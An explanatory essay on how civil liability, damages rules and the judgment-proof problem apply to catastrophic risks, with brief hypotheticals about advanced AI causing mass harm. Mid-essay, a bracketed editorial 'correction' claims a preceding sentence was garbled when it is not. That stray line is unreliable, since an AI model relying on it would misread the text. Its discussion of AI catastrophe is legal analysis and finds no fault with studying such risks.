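# Civil liability for catastrophic risk: who pays and how the payments are set

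## What is civil liability, and how could it prevent a catastrophe?

Civil liability is the legal duty to pay money to people one has harmed, who can sue to enforce it. For accidents, it rests mostly on tort law. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money, called damages. A driver who runs over a pedestrian may have committed a tort, and so may a factory owner whose fire spreads next door. The money goes to the victim, but a company that expects to pay for its accidents also has a financial reason to prevent them. Economists say such a company internalises the harm, meaning that it counts other people's losses among its own costs.

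It is much less clear how well this reasoning applies when the accident could be enormous. Judges and economists developed the theory by considering accidents involving barges, cars and building sites. A reactor meltdown, a blowout at an offshore oil well or a disaster involving advanced AI could do more harm than the responsible company could pay for, and in the extreme case could leave nobody to pay.

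### What happens in a tort case

In a tort case, the victim (the plaintiff) sues the person or company she blames (the defendant), whereas the state brings a criminal case. The plaintiff has to prove each element of the wrong. For careless injury, the most common basis for a tort lawsuit, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, broke that duty, and caused her harm by breaking it.

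The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes an old English case that has all of these elements. A farmer had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The harm was the burnt cottages, the duty was the ordinary one of taking care around other people's property, and causation was easy to show because the fire had travelled from the rick. The farmer argued that he had done his best. The court believed him but still held him liable, because judges measure a defendant against a reasonable person and make no allowance for poor judgment.

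The plaintiff has to show only that each element is more likely true than not, a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If she succeeds, the court orders the defendant to pay compensatory damages, which are meant to make good her loss. American courts occasionally add punitive damages to punish or deter. The two sides settle most cases before trial, so a court's likely award matters mainly as a reference point for their negotiations.

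Courts don't award damages for every real loss. They generally refuse claims for purely economic loss, such as lost business where the accident damaged nothing the plaintiff owned. A long chain of causes between the conduct and the harm is another obstacle to recovering damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation. No individual could bring a tort suit over it, however much it damaged society.

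### Compensation and deterrence

Tort law has two practical aims, compensating victims and deterring harm, and a policy can easily achieve one without the other. For example, a public fund can compensate victims without making anyone more careful, and a fine paid to the treasury can deter a company but gives victims nothing.

In 1881, Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued that tort law fails as a way to compensate victims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he reasoned that lawsuits take a lot of time and money, that they compensate only victims whose injurer was at fault and can afford to pay, and that people who want compensation would do better to insure themselves. Holmes concluded that the purpose of tort law must be to hold people responsible for damage and deter them from creating dangers. New Zealand acted on a similar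 view of compensation in 1974, when it replaced the right to sue for personal injury with a general accident scheme.

Many philosophers object to describing liability this way. They hold that tort law expresses what people owe one another and is not a tool for managing the cost of accidents. This is a serious disagreement about what justifies the law, but it doesn't settle whether the threat of payment changes what companies do. That factual question matters a great deal for catastrophes, because compensation comes too late for the dead. Steven Shavell (2018) makes this point formally in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If there is a limit to how much good money can do a person, and an injury is worse than that limit, no payment makes the victim whole. Preventing such accidents is then worth more than any later settlement.

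### How much care is enough

Nobody can remove every risk, so a court that punishes carelessness has to decide how much care to demand. The economic approach is based on expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 3% chance of a $100,000 loss is an expected harm of $3,000, which is the average loss per occasion if someone took the same risk many times.

The best-known statement of the test comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug crew rearranging barges at a Manhattan pier set six of them adrift. One, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she went down with her cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier. Was her owner careless too? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll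 Towing Co*, wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that a barge breaks away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. Hand put no numbers to any of the three. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that on the other side "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He decided that the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

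Few precautions remove a danger completely, so the test is more useful when it compares the cost of a precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm. Suppose a company with $20 billion of assets runs an activity that has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident doing $100 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $400 million a year would halve the chance, to 1 in 200, and so prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. By Hand's test, the company should buy it. A second precaution at the same price that halved the chance again, to 1 in 400, would prevent only another $250 million, so the company should not buy that one.

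### Negligence and strict liability

Whether the company *will* buy the precaution depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, it pays only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) describes this as a difference in duties: a driver has a duty not to injure people negligently, while someone who blasts rock with dynamite has a duty not to injure them "full stop".

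Strict liability gives companies a reason to take care. Even careful companies have to pay for the harm they cause, but care makes them less likely to cause any. The table shows the yearly cost to the company in the example, assuming it would pay any damages in full.

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | nothing | $400 million for the precaution |
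| Negligence | $1 billion in expected damages | $400 million for the precaution |
| Strict liability | $1 billion in expected damages | $900 million: the precaution plus $500 million in expected damages |

With no liability, the company does not buy the precaution. Under strict liability or negligence it does, because buying it leaves the company $100 million better off under strict liability and $600 million better off under negligence, where a careful company pays no damages. Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $500 million of expected harm.

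The negligence row slightly favors that rule because it follows Shavell's worked example, in which a careless firm is liable for all the harm from any accident. A stricter court might require proof that the missing precaution would have prevented this particular accident. A precaution that halves the chance of an accident would have prevented about half of all such accidents, which is just short of "more probable than not", so a careless firm could sometimes avoid liability.

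Strict liability and negligence also differ in what a court has to know. Under strict liability, it needs to know the size of the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it also needs to know what the precaution would have cost, how much good it would have done, and what the company actually did. If judges overestimate the cost of safety training, they will require too little of it, and if they measure care badly, companies may take too much care for fear of a mistaken verdict. Courts never assess some kinds of care at all. In Shavell's example, a strictly liable builder may replace an old crane because he would have to pay for an accident, while a builder under the negligence rule may keep it because he knows how hard it would be for anyone to prove that he needed a newer one.

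Safety research is a more important case. If courts do not treat a failure to do this research as carelessness, paying for it does little to reduce the damages a company can expect to owe. The incentive is weakest where nobody yet knows how to make the activity safe, because a company can follow every established practice and still run a large risk. Weil argues that companies building the most advanced AI systems are in this position.

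### Deciding how much of the activity to undertake

Under a negligence rule, even a court that judged care perfectly would overlook how much of an activity a person does. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes this amount from the care the person takes. A driver, for example, chooses both how carefully to drive and how many miles to drive, and more miles mean more accidents however carefully he drives.

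In his model *x* is the level of care, *y* the level of activity, and *l*(*x*) the expected harm from each unit of activity, which falls as care rises. The benefit to the injurer, after the cost of care, is *a*(*x*, *y*). What society gains is

*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* · *l*(*x*).

A strictly liable injurer pays damages equal to the expected harm he causes, so the choice that is best for him is also best for society. Under negligence, he takes the care that courts demand and pays no damages, so he considers only his own benefit after the cost of care. He therefore expands the activity until one more unit brings him no net benefit, although each unit still causes expected harm to others. In an example from Shavell's later article, a car trip costs the driver $50 in care and causes $70 of expected harm to others. The trip is worth making for society only if the driver values it at more than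 $120, but under negligence he makes it whenever he values it at more than $50.

Strict liability also reduces risky activity when the injurer is a business, because it raises prices. Competing taxi firms that are strictly liable add the expected cost of accidents to the fare, so people take fewer taxis. Under negligence, the fare doesn't include that cost, so people take too many rides and too many pedestrians are injured.

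Suppose the company with the $100 billion risk earns $700 million a year from its activity before it pays for care or damages. With the precaution in place, the activity costs $900 million a year: $400 million for the precaution and $500 million for the harm that remains. Under negligence, the company pays only for the precaution, so it makes a profit of $300 million a year and carries on. Under strict liability, if it would actually pay in full, it faces a loss of $200 million a year and has to shrink the activity, redesign it, move it somewhere less dangerous or give it up.

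Shavell thought courts could not treat too much activity as negligence, because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. In practice, courts rarely try. Weil points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people on the road.

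The simple version of Shavell's result assumes that only the injurer can affect the risk, the legal system costs nothing to run, and nobody minds risk as such. When victims can also reduce the danger, strict liability gives them less reason to keep away from the hazard, because they know they will be compensated. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives in general, since each side would have to bear the whole loss and only one can. Obvious cases aside, this weakness seems small to me for catastrophic risks. People who live downwind of a reactor are leading ordinary lives, and higher compensation is unlikely to draw anyone into danger.

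[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "For catastrophic risks this weakness seems small: people who live downwind of a reactor are leading ordinary lives, and a larger cheque is unlikely to draw anyone into a disaster."]

A more serious objection is that strict liability may discourage useful activities. Weil replies that it does so only when expected damages approach the benefits, which is when society should want a company to hesitate. This holds if the company's earnings reflect what the activity is worth to everyone. If much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, the company pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it may give up an activity that is worth continuing.

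### Abnormally dangerous activities

Negligence is the ordinary rule in American and English law, and strict liability survives in what Shavell called "pockets". An early example is *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mines. The House of Lords made the reservoir's owner pay although he was not at fault.

American courts use the term "abnormally dangerous" for some activities. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting is the standard example. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Alan Sykes, 2007) lists the six factors in the previous Restatement: a high degree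 of risk, the likelihood of great harm, the inability of reasonable care to remove the risk, how uncommon the activity is, how badly it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Sykes discusses a 1979 chemical leak at a railway yard near Chicago, where a tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid. The clean-up cost just under $1 million, and the yard's owner sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. The trial court applied strict liability. Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision on appeal because carelessness had caused the leak and a well-maintained tank car would hardly ever spill, so negligence law could deal with the problem. He reasoned that strict liability belongs where more care would be futile and the remaining ways to prevent accidents are to relocate the activity, change it or do less of it. His model case involved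 a balloonist in the 1820s who landed in a New York vegetable garden, where the crowd that ran to help him trampled the crop. The balloonist could not have steered the balloon however careful he was, but he could have flown in a less populated area.

This is close to Shavell's argument about activity levels. The requirement that an activity be uncommon is harder to defend. Shavell calls it a mistake because the danger from one company's blasting, and the benefit of strict liability, are the same whether or not other companies blast too. He found no other country with such a requirement. Some US courts have used it to keep dam operation, petroleum storage and the transport of hazardous substances under negligence. A dangerous technology could therefore qualify for strict liability while it is rare and lose that status as it spreads. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful and poorly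 understood AI systems as abnormally dangerous, but this requirement could prevent them from doing so.

### Three sizes of harm

All of these results assume that the company pays what it owes. Whether it can depends on the size of the harm.

Some harms are small enough that the company responsible can pay for them in full. If a company with $20 billion in assets causes a $2 billion accident, it can compensate every victim and stay in business, so the theory of civil liability applies more or less as it stands.

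Other harm is more than the company can pay for. The $100 billion accident in the example is five times what the company owns, so even if it pays everything it has, other people bear $80 billion of the loss. Weil gives the case of an AI system that kills one million people, where the damages would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Harm past the point of bankruptcy costs the company nothing more, so the company has no financial reason to prevent it. That point depends on who is paying. A company worth $1 trillion, or a group of insurers, might be able to pay for an accident that would ruin a company worth $20 billion.

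The most extreme disasters would leave nobody able to demand payment. Nobody can sue over human extinction, or collect a judgment if the disaster has destroyed the legal system. A richer defendant or a bigger insurance policy would not change this.

Liability is hard to use against catastrophe because the harm may exceed what a company can pay or leave no one to sue. In either case, the company in the example may turn down a $400 million precaution that is plainly worth buying, because it will never pay the damages that were supposed to motivate it.

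## How large should the payment be?

As a starting point, a company that harms others should pay an amount equal to the harm. Courts ordinarily order that amount, as Polinsky and Shavell note in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (2012). To see what happens when the payment differs from the harm, suppose for now that the company with the $100 billion risk could pay any sum a court ordered.

If the company is strictly liable for the full $100 billion, it buys the $400 million precaution because doing so saves it $500 million a year in expected damages. If courts undervalued the harm and awarded only $60 billion, the precaution would save $300 million a year, and the company wouldn't buy it. The same is true of any award below $80 billion.

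Awards that are too large can also lead a company to spend too much on precautions or give up a worthwhile activity. Facing a $200 billion bill, the company would buy the second precaution as well, spending $400 million a year to prevent $250 million of expected harm, because it would save $500 million in expected damages. If the activity earned $1.2 billion a year instead of $700 million, society would gain $300 million a year with only the first precaution in place, since care and the remaining harm would cost $900 million. But with damages doubled, the company's cheapest plan would be to buy both precautions for $800 million and expect to pay $500 million in damages. That total of $1.3 billion is more than the activity earns, so the company would shut it down.

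Errors in the award matter less under negligence. A careful company owes nothing, so taking the precaution saves it all of its expected damages, and any award above $40 billion is enough to make it buy the precaution. An inflated award doesn't lead to excessive precaution either, provided the court judges care accurately, because the company has no reason to do more than meet the standard. If courts sometimes find careful companies negligent by mistake, the size of the award matters again.

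Polinsky and Shavell report that several scholars would make the injurer pay the victim's legal costs as well as for the harm, because lawsuits use up time and money. For a $100 billion accident, this would change the payment only slightly, and it matters much less than the fact that some injurers never pay at all.

### Harm that nobody traces

Victims may not know who hurt them, or may lack the evidence to prove it. Suppose a company's accidents each do $1 billion of harm, and victims hold it liable for one in four. If it pays $1 billion each time it loses in court, it pays $1 billion for every $4 billion of harm, so it has only a quarter of the incentive it should have to prevent accidents.

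Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Let *H* be the harm, *p* the probability that a court holds the company liable for harm it has caused, and *D* the total damages when that happens. The company expects to pay *p* × *D* per accident. For that to equal the harm,

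*p* × *D* = *H*, so *D* = *H*/*p*.

If *H* is $1 billion and *p* is one quarter, the company should pay $4 billion each time a court holds it liable. Of this, $1 billion compensates the victims and $3 billion is punitive. The punitive part accounts for the harm from the three accidents that, on average, go untraced for each one that is traced.

The formula depends on the chance that the company is caught, which courts can rarely observe because nobody has a list of the accidents that went undetected. Suppose a company does $1 billion of harm and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. If the jury thinks the chance is one in two, it will award $2 billion, and the company will expect to pay only half of the harm it does.

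For most catastrophes, the multiplier makes little difference. A reactor meltdown is hard to hide, so *p* is close to one and *H*/*p* is close to *H*. The multiplier matters more when a disaster's origin is hard to prove, as with an epidemic that may have begun in a laboratory. If victims had a one-in-four chance of proving the source of a $100 billion disaster, the correct award would be $400 billion.

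### What American courts allow

American courts do not follow this formula. They usually award punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, which covers malice, recklessness and, in some states, gross negligence. A person is reckless if he knows of facts that create a high risk to others and goes ahead anyway, even if he doesn't realize how high the risk is. A company that was merely careless therefore pays no punitive damages, even if it escapes liability three times out of four.

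The law professor Steve Calandrillo (2012) argues that this requirement has no economic justification. He thinks courts should award punitive damages whenever a defendant has escaped liability before, deliberately or by luck. He also warns that enormous awards based only on moral offence can deter too much and raise prices.

The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a case about a repainted car that BMW had sold as new, the Court rejected punitive damages 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003, reprinted in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*), it overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional,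 and that the limit might be 1:1 when the compensation is substantial.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which arose from a catastrophic oil spill. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Its captain, a relapsed alcoholic who had been drinking that evening, had left the bridge two minutes before a necessary turn. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon, and an appeals court cut this to $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court reduced it again, to $507.5 million, which equalled the compensatory damages. By then, Exxon had spent or agreed to pay about $3.4 billion on the clean-up, criminal penalties, environmental restoration and voluntary settlements.

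The justices objected mainly to the unpredictability of punitive awards. One study of state trials found that the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in jury awards was 0.62:1, but the mean was 2.90:1 because a few awards were enormous. The justices wanted even a "bad man" to be able to foresee the penalty. They doubted that better jury instructions would help, and they rejected a fixed dollar limit because no injury is standard and a court cannot readily update the figure. They therefore settled on a ratio of 1:1, slightly above the median, for maritime cases in which the defendant was reckless but had acted without malice or a drive for profit.

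A cap on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages limits how far a court can correct for undetected accidents. At 1:1, total damages are at most twice the harm, which is enough only if victims hold the company liable at least half the time. A company that causes $1 billion in harm and is held liable one time in four would pay $2 billion instead of $4 billion. A 9:1 cap would be enough for any company that is held liable at least one time in ten.

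The justices accepted that a higher ratio may be right when wrongdoing is hard to detect, so American law leaves some room for the multiplier. They also pointed out that a huge oil spill inevitably attracts prosecutors and plaintiffs. When liability is almost certain, the *H*/*p* formula implies punitive damages of roughly zero, so the $507.5 million that survived was more than deterrence required and makes better sense as punishment. Sharkey (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence as a reason for punitive damages and increasingly relies on retribution, although state courts and legislatures can still aim for deterrence.

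Rules on punitive damages also vary widely by place. Virginia caps them at $350,000, Nebraska forbids them, and courts in France and Germany do not award them.

It is hard to tell whether punitive damages make companies safer. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared American states with and without them on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only a handful of states lack punitive damages, and a company based in one of them can still face punitive damages in other states where it sells. The theory also predicts little benefit from awards that are unrelated to the chance of being caught.

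### Putting a price on deaths

Every formula so far needs a monetary figure for the harm. A burnt warehouse can be valued at market prices, but a death is much harder to value. *Tort Damages* (Arlen 1998) treats death and serious injury separately from the loss of goods that money can replace.

Courts base damages for a wrongful death mostly on the family's financial loss, which depends heavily on what the dead person would have earned. This measure gives low damages for the death of a child or a pensioner.

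Economists who assess safety regulations instead use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow.

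A hypothetical accident shows how far the two measures differ. It has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people. The average victim would have earned $50,000 a year for another 30 years, or $1.5 million in total, ignoring interest and the victim's own living costs.

| Measure | One death | 100,000 deaths | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $1.5 million | $150 billion | $75 million |
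| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $1.42 trillion | $710 million |

The second measure is more than nine times the first. A precaution costing $400 million a year would look like a waste of money if a court counted only lost earnings, but a bargain if it used the government's figure. The choice of measure matters even when the company could never pay either total, because the result of Hand's test depends on the size of the harm.

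The higher figure, $14.2 million, is better for deterrence because it reflects how much people want to stay alive. But it is based on small risks, and nobody can say what sum a person would accept in return for certain death. It also doesn't show that a bereaved family needs that much money.

### Damage to nature and to business

Courts often measure environmental damage by the cost of repairing it. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion cleaning up its oil spill in Alaska and agreed to pay at least $900 million more towards restoring natural resources. Repair costs leave out what people lose while a coast recovers, and they can't measure the loss when a species dies out. Economists can ask people what they would pay to prevent such losses, but the answers are hypothetical and easy to dispute.

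An accident can cause businesses heavy losses without damaging their property. The jury in the Exxon case awarded commercial fishermen $287 million for their economic losses, but under the general rule against claims for purely economic loss, a hotel that lost customers would often get nothing. The rule makes some economic sense, because tourists who avoid an oiled beach spend their money elsewhere, and other hotels' gains offset part of the loss. But suppose $30 billion of the losses in the $100 billion accident were purely economic losses that no one else's gains offset. If courts refused to compensate them, the company would face damages of $70 billion. The precaution would then save the company only $350 million a year, so the company would not buy it.

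### Putting a price on extinction

Some economists and lawyers have tried to extend the same arithmetic to human extinction. Nobody could collect the resulting sum in court, but it could help decide how much to spend on prevention. It would matter for liability only if a court could make defendants pay for the risk before any catastrophe happens, as Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

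In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, the judge in the railway-yard case, made the best-known attempt to put a dollar value on human extinction. He counted six billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. The value per life is strikingly low because Posner divided his normal figure of a few million dollars by about a hundred when the probability of death was below one in a million, as Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book.

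Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the discount persuasive. One was that people ignore tiny risks. They do ignore some, but they exaggerate those they dread or cannot control. Another was that the value people put on a life changes when risks are very large, so it might also change when they are very small. Parson replied that in standard models this value settles to a constant once the risk falls below about one in a thousand.

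The discount also leads to an absurd result. Posner considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a yearly probability of 1 in 250,000. For this case he went back to $2 million per life, which put the loss at $3 quadrillion. He therefore valued the loss of a quarter of humanity at five times his figure for the loss of everyone.

Later estimates differ widely, mainly because of disagreement over how to count people who have not been born. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a value of $150 quintillion for all present and future lives, at $50,000 each. On that basis, it could make sense to spend $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike, more than nine times the world's annual economic output. The article also cites a 2007 calculation by the economist Jason Matheny, who found that ordinary monetary values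 for a life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity would die out within a generation anyway.

More recent work has tried to avoid the problem by leaving future people out. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, describes a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing the extinction risk from AI. In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing, and in his main version the figure is above 8%. Anyone who counts future people has to choose a discount rate, and the usual rates give strange answers. At 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now.

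Parson also had a more general objection to pricing such risks. Posner had estimated a particle collider's net benefit at $400 million, before counting the remote danger that it could destroy the Earth. He put the cost of that danger at $500 million, so the collider failed the test. Using a lower probability estimate from physicists at the European laboratory CERN reduces that cost to $10 million, and the collider passes easily. Parson thought that people mostly use numbers this flexible to justify decisions already made. He accepted cost-benefit analysis for asteroids, where the question is how to buy safety cheaply, but not for choices about scientific freedom or civil liberties, which people do not value the way they value consumer goods.

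This objection is strong when the price is supposed to be exact. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million, Posner's $600 trillion implies an expected harm of $6 million a year, while $150 quintillion implies $1.5 trillion. No court could set damages from a range that wide. The estimates can still show that a risk deserves more attention than it gets, since even Posner's very low price per life made some neglected precautions look worthwhile.

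### Should useful activities pay less?

A company might deserve a lower bill if its activity benefits people who never pay for it. For example, when a firm develops a new medicine or reactor, its competitors learn from the work and may use that knowledge for free.

If the company earning $700 million a year also brings other people $400 million a year in benefits that it cannot charge for, the total benefit is $1.1 billion. Care and the remaining harm come to $900 million, so the activity is worth $200 million a year to society. Under strict liability for the full harm, the company would still close.

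A legislature could keep the company open by cutting damages to 60% of the harm. Or it could leave damages unchanged and pay the company a subsidy of $400 million a year, equal to the benefit the company gives away. The table compares the results.

| Policy | Company's yearly profit with the precaution | Company's yearly profit without it | What the company does | Yearly gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
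| Full damages | −$200 million | −$300 million | closes | nothing |
| Damages cut to 60% | nothing | $100 million | stays open without the precaution | $100 million |
| Full damages and a subsidy | $200 million | $100 million | stays open with the precaution | $200 million |

Reducing damages keeps the activity viable but undermines the incentive to carry it out safely. The reduction is worth most to the companies that do the most harm, whereas a subsidy can be tied to the benefit and directed to the particular work that helps others. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that private companies have strong incentives to develop dangerous capabilities and weaker ones to invest in defences, partly because defences also help their rivals. If so, the benefits of safety research to others are a reason to subsidise that research, but not to reduce damages for accidents.

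A subsidy requires somebody to estimate the benefit and taxpayers to fund the payment, and companies will lobby for more than they deserve. A legislature that refuses to spend the money may prefer a negligence rule to a discount, since the company would then stay open and still buy the precaution. But victims would bear the remaining harm, and the company would get the same relief even if its work benefited nobody else.

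### Paying one amount and receiving another

So far we have assumed that the victim receives whatever the company pays, as normally happens in a lawsuit. But the two amounts can differ, because the payment is meant to deter the company and the award is meant to compensate the victim. The award also affects whether suing is worthwhile for the victim.

Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, studied what happens when a government sets the defendant's payment separately from the plaintiff's award. They concluded that the defendant's payment should be as high as possible. The government can then lower the plaintiff's award, which reduces lawsuits and legal costs without weakening the defendant's incentive to take care.

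Suppose a company causes 100 accidents that each do $1 million of harm. If victims receive the full $1 million, 80 of them sue, and the company pays $80 million. If the award falls to $600,000, perhaps only 50 sue, 30 fewer than before. The government can still make the company pay $80 million in total by charging it $1.6 million per case, giving $600,000 to the victim and keeping the other $1 million.

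Polinsky and Che argued that if too few people would sue otherwise, it may be best for victims to receive more than defendants pay, with the government adding the difference.

Separating what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives also changes how much each side spends on the case. A defendant with $1.6 million at stake will spend more on lawyers than one with $1 million at stake, and a plaintiff who can win only $600,000 will spend less. Counting lawsuits is therefore not enough to measure the savings. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2004) examines this complication. The two sides also have a reason to settle privately for about $1 million and leave the government out, although Polinsky and Che found that settlements did not change the character of their results.

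Separating what a company pays from what victims receive would help when setting the price of a death. A company could pay $14.2 million for each person it killed, so that it took the right amount of care. The family would receive enough to replace the lost income, and the rest would go to a public fund. The $3 billion in punitive damages from the earlier example could also go to a fund, since the victims in court have already received their $1 billion. That fund could help people whose injuries nobody had managed to trace.

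The hard part of following this advice in a catastrophe is making the payment "as high as possible", because the company in the example has only $20 billion to pay with.

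## What happens when the harm is larger than the company can pay?

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied the term to anyone who cannot pay in full, though some use it only for people who own nothing. He pointed out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way.

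The company in the example has $20 billion of assets and a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. It can lose only the $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million a year, a fifth of the expected harm. The $400 million precaution would halve the chance of an accident, saving the company $100 million a year. The company turns it down, although it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $80 billion to lose.

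The company has even less reason to limit the *size* of an accident. A containment system that cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion would also prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the company nothing, because the company would go bankrupt either way. The company may even prefer rare, enormous accidents to common, moderate ones. Suppose a different design had a 1-in-10 chance each year of a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is again $1 billion a year, but the company could pay for this accident in full and would have to. It therefore expects to pay $800 million a year less with the design that could bankrupt it.

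### Too much of the activity

A judgment-proof company also undertakes too much of a dangerous activity. The company in the example earns $700 million a year before it pays for care or damages. If it had to pay in full, it would close. The table shows what happens under strict liability when the company can lose at most $20 billion.

| Yearly amounts | With the precaution | Without the precaution |
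|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $700 million | $700 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $400 million | nothing |
| Company's expected loss from accidents | $100 million | $200 million |
| Company's profit | $200 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm that others bear | $400 million | $800 million |
| Gain to society | −$200 million | −$300 million |

The company stays open and skips the precaution, which is the worst result for everyone else. It would run any activity that earned more than $200 million a year, but society gains only if the activity earns more than $900 million with the precaution or $1 billion without it. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses.

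The company is unlikely to insure against the full harm, because a fair premium without the precaution would be $1 billion a year, and $800 million of that would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell showed that a company with few enough assets will buy no cover at all, which is one reason some laws make insurance compulsory.

### Why negligence can work better

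Under negligence, a company that takes the required precaution avoids all of its expected damages, rather than half of them as under strict liability. Shavell found that companies therefore start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. The next table applies his result to the $400 million precaution.

| Company's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Who buys the precaution? |
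|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | neither company |
| $60 billion | $300 million | $600 million | only the company under negligence |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | both companies |

A negligence rule therefore gets companies with between $40 billion and $80 billion to take the precaution, but not a company with $20 billion. The rule also depends on a clear standard that courts can enforce. If victims of the $60 billion company could prove its carelessness only half the time, the precaution would save the company $300 million instead of $600 million, and the company would not take it.

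Nor does negligence cure the excess of activity, since the $60 billion company would buy the precaution and carry on at society's expense.

Shavell simplified his model by treating care as effort, which doesn't use up the company's money. A later paper with nearly the same title, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. According to Beard (1990), as summarised in Che and Spier's *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008), a judgment-proof company might even take too much care. After an accident, victims cannot collect money the company has already spent on safety, so they in effect pay part of the safety bill. This matters little when accidents are rare. In the example, the chance of an accident with the $400 million precaution in place is 1 in 200, so the precaution's effective cost falls by only $2 million a year.

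### Keeping assets out of reach

A company has a good deal of control over how much its victims can collect, though its assets have been treated as fixed so far. Che and Spier describe how New York taxi owners used this control in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41%. Many injured people won in court but could collect nothing. Most owners carried minimal insurance. Their most valuable property was the medallion, a cab operating licence worth about $275,000, and they borrowed so heavily against it that the lender had first claim on nearly all its value. Owners of large fleets also split them into many small companies, each with two or three medallions.

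Business owners have long limited their liability by dividing a business among companies that own very little. In a case Verstein retells in *Incorporating Responsibility*, a New York cab hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. The cab's owners had divided their fleet of twenty among ten companies with no other assets. The court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough reason to make the people behind them pay. American law rarely requires companies to have more. When Shavell wrote in 1986, Delaware set no minimum capital for a new company, and Kentucky had abolished its $1,000 requirement.

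A large company can do the same thing with a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. The parent usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts, though courts make exceptions. If the company in the example moved its dangerous activity into a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets, the precaution would save the group just $5 million a year.

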